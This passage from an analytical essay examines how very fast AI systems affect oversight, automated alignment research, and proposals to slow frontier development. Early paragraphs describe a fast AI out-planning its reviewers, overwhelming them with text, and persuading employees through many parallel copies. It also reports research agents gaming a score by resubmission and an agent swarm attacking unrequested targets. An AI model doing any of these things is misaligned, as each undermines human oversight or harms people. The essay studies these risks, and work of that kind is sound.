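The attack becomes possible at a k of about 6, but the advantage soon levels off. Raising k from 50 to 1,000 saves the attacker only 1.6 days, and infinite speed would save only another two hours. The defenders can reduce the attacker's advantage by getting faster themselves. If they could deliver the repair in one day, the attacker would need a k of about 83 to finish first.

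A fast mind could also out-plan the people in charge of it. If they take a day to review a proposal and k = 1,000, the mind has 2.7 years of thinking time to prepare for their decision. It could imagine a hundred ways the review might go and spend ten days planning for each. If it wrote down its thoughts at 250 words a minute, it would produce 360 million words. A reviewer reading at that pace for eight hours would read one word in every 3,000.

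The reviewers can stop the program while they think, which they couldn't do with a human rival, and this eliminates the 2.7 years. Stopping it is harder if the system is doing something that can't wait, such as running a power grid, or if a competitor leaves its own system running. Another AI could read all 360 million words, but then people would have to trust that AI.

Extra time also does little for a mind that lacks the necessary knowledge or access. A fast mind can't deduce a random 12-character password, and it gets no extra guesses if a website locks the account after five wrong ones. It might persuade an employee to reveal the password, but only if it can talk to one. If it can, a five-second pause in the conversation gives it 83 minutes to choose its next sentence.

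A fast AI system may not need to be very persuasive if there are enough copies of it, since a thousand copies could each try to persuade a different employee. AI incidents in 2026 involved many fast agents working at once rather than superhuman insight.

### Can fast AI do the safety research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ord thinks speed would probably help this research less than it helps make AI more capable, so safety might not keep up. He expects AI that improves AI to speed up the creation of risks more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond.

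The best evidence that fast AI can help comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures in small language models, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes or saying something the model has privately identified as false.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They couldn't see the test questions or have a stronger model write the training data.

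The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each test, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test hidden from the agents.

On that hidden test, the top method for each of the ten failures did better than the untrained model. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and her colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 people who had published research on these failures. These people had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and they covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

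That comparison favours the agents because they, unlike the people, could learn from each result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Of 1,601 methods across all the runs, 39 involved cheating, most often resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

Even these agents spent much of their time waiting for training to finish. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, so the 150 methods took at most 1.6 hours each on average. If each method used its full half-hour of training, infinitely fast agents could have tried only about three times as many. Chen and her colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on something for days. A month is long enough to run 1,440 half-hour experiments one after another, but only ten three-day experiments. The researchers therefore worry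 that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The agents also needed few new ideas. Of their methods for stopping models from agreeing with users, 98 per cent built on one published approach. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference, which suggests that they already had the knowledge they needed.

This might not be true of problems whose solutions nobody knows how to test. One is how to get a model to report what it knows when people have no other way to find out. Researchers can test a model's honesty on questions they can answer themselves, but it might be honest on those and not on questions they can't answer. Solving this may take an idea nobody has had yet, and it is hard to see what score the agents could try to raise in the meantime.

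*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on such problems could go wrong even if the AI doing it is trying to help. The research could produce a convincing case for the next system's safety that contains a critical mistake neither people nor AI notice. Speed makes this worse if it produces more work that depends on the same mistake. Suppose a thousand studies rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, all thousand are wrong, and another thousand from similar agents probably wouldn't reveal the error. Similarly, if chemists who all believed in phlogiston had worked faster, they would have produced more work based on the same error.

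### Whether to slow down

One reason to slow AI development is to give this research more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

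Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were so limited that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is strongest if the pace of safety research depends on how long experiments take, because a year's delay would then give researchers another year to run them.

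Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. This is a good reason to want rules from outside the industry, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

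Elon Musk also backed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't slow AI that improves AI, since Anthropic's acceleration came from models it hadn't released.

Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

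Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, but could use it for safety work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

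How much a wait slows development depends on how long a company takes to build each generation. The table gives the number of generations per year, assuming that work on the next generation stops during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore hardly matter to a company that takes four months per generation, but it would matter a lot if AI cut that time to five days. In Ord's models, growth becomes infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and a fixed wait prevents that. The real slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests, because people and older AI models would keep working during the wait.

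If speed is enough, the exception for safety work could be the most valuable part of the plan. At k = 50, each copy of the new model could do about 12 years of safety research in 90 days. If knowledge matters most, the copies would also need records of how earlier models failed. If alignment needs an idea that wouldn't occur to them, they might spend those years improving tests for failures people already understand.

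OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. This fits the belief that quality matters more than speed. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

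A model's perplexity stays the same when it runs 1,000 times faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore keep its model's perplexity above the lowest level allowed while giving the model much more time to think. OpenAI would also use other tests, and those would have to measure what the model can do with the extra time. Amodei's waiting period has the opposite weakness, because a single new model could be far more capable than the last however long the company waits before using it.

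Some critics want a ban rather than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes US congressman Greg Casar, who has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first, and partly because he believes companies can build them safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this safely.

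The objection matters most if safety depends on a missing idea. Researchers might then run many useful experiments during a delay of a year or two and still not find the idea. Amodei also proposes blocking models that pass certain capability levels until safety has improved to match. That would suit this case better than a fixed number of days, but he hasn't said what the levels should be.
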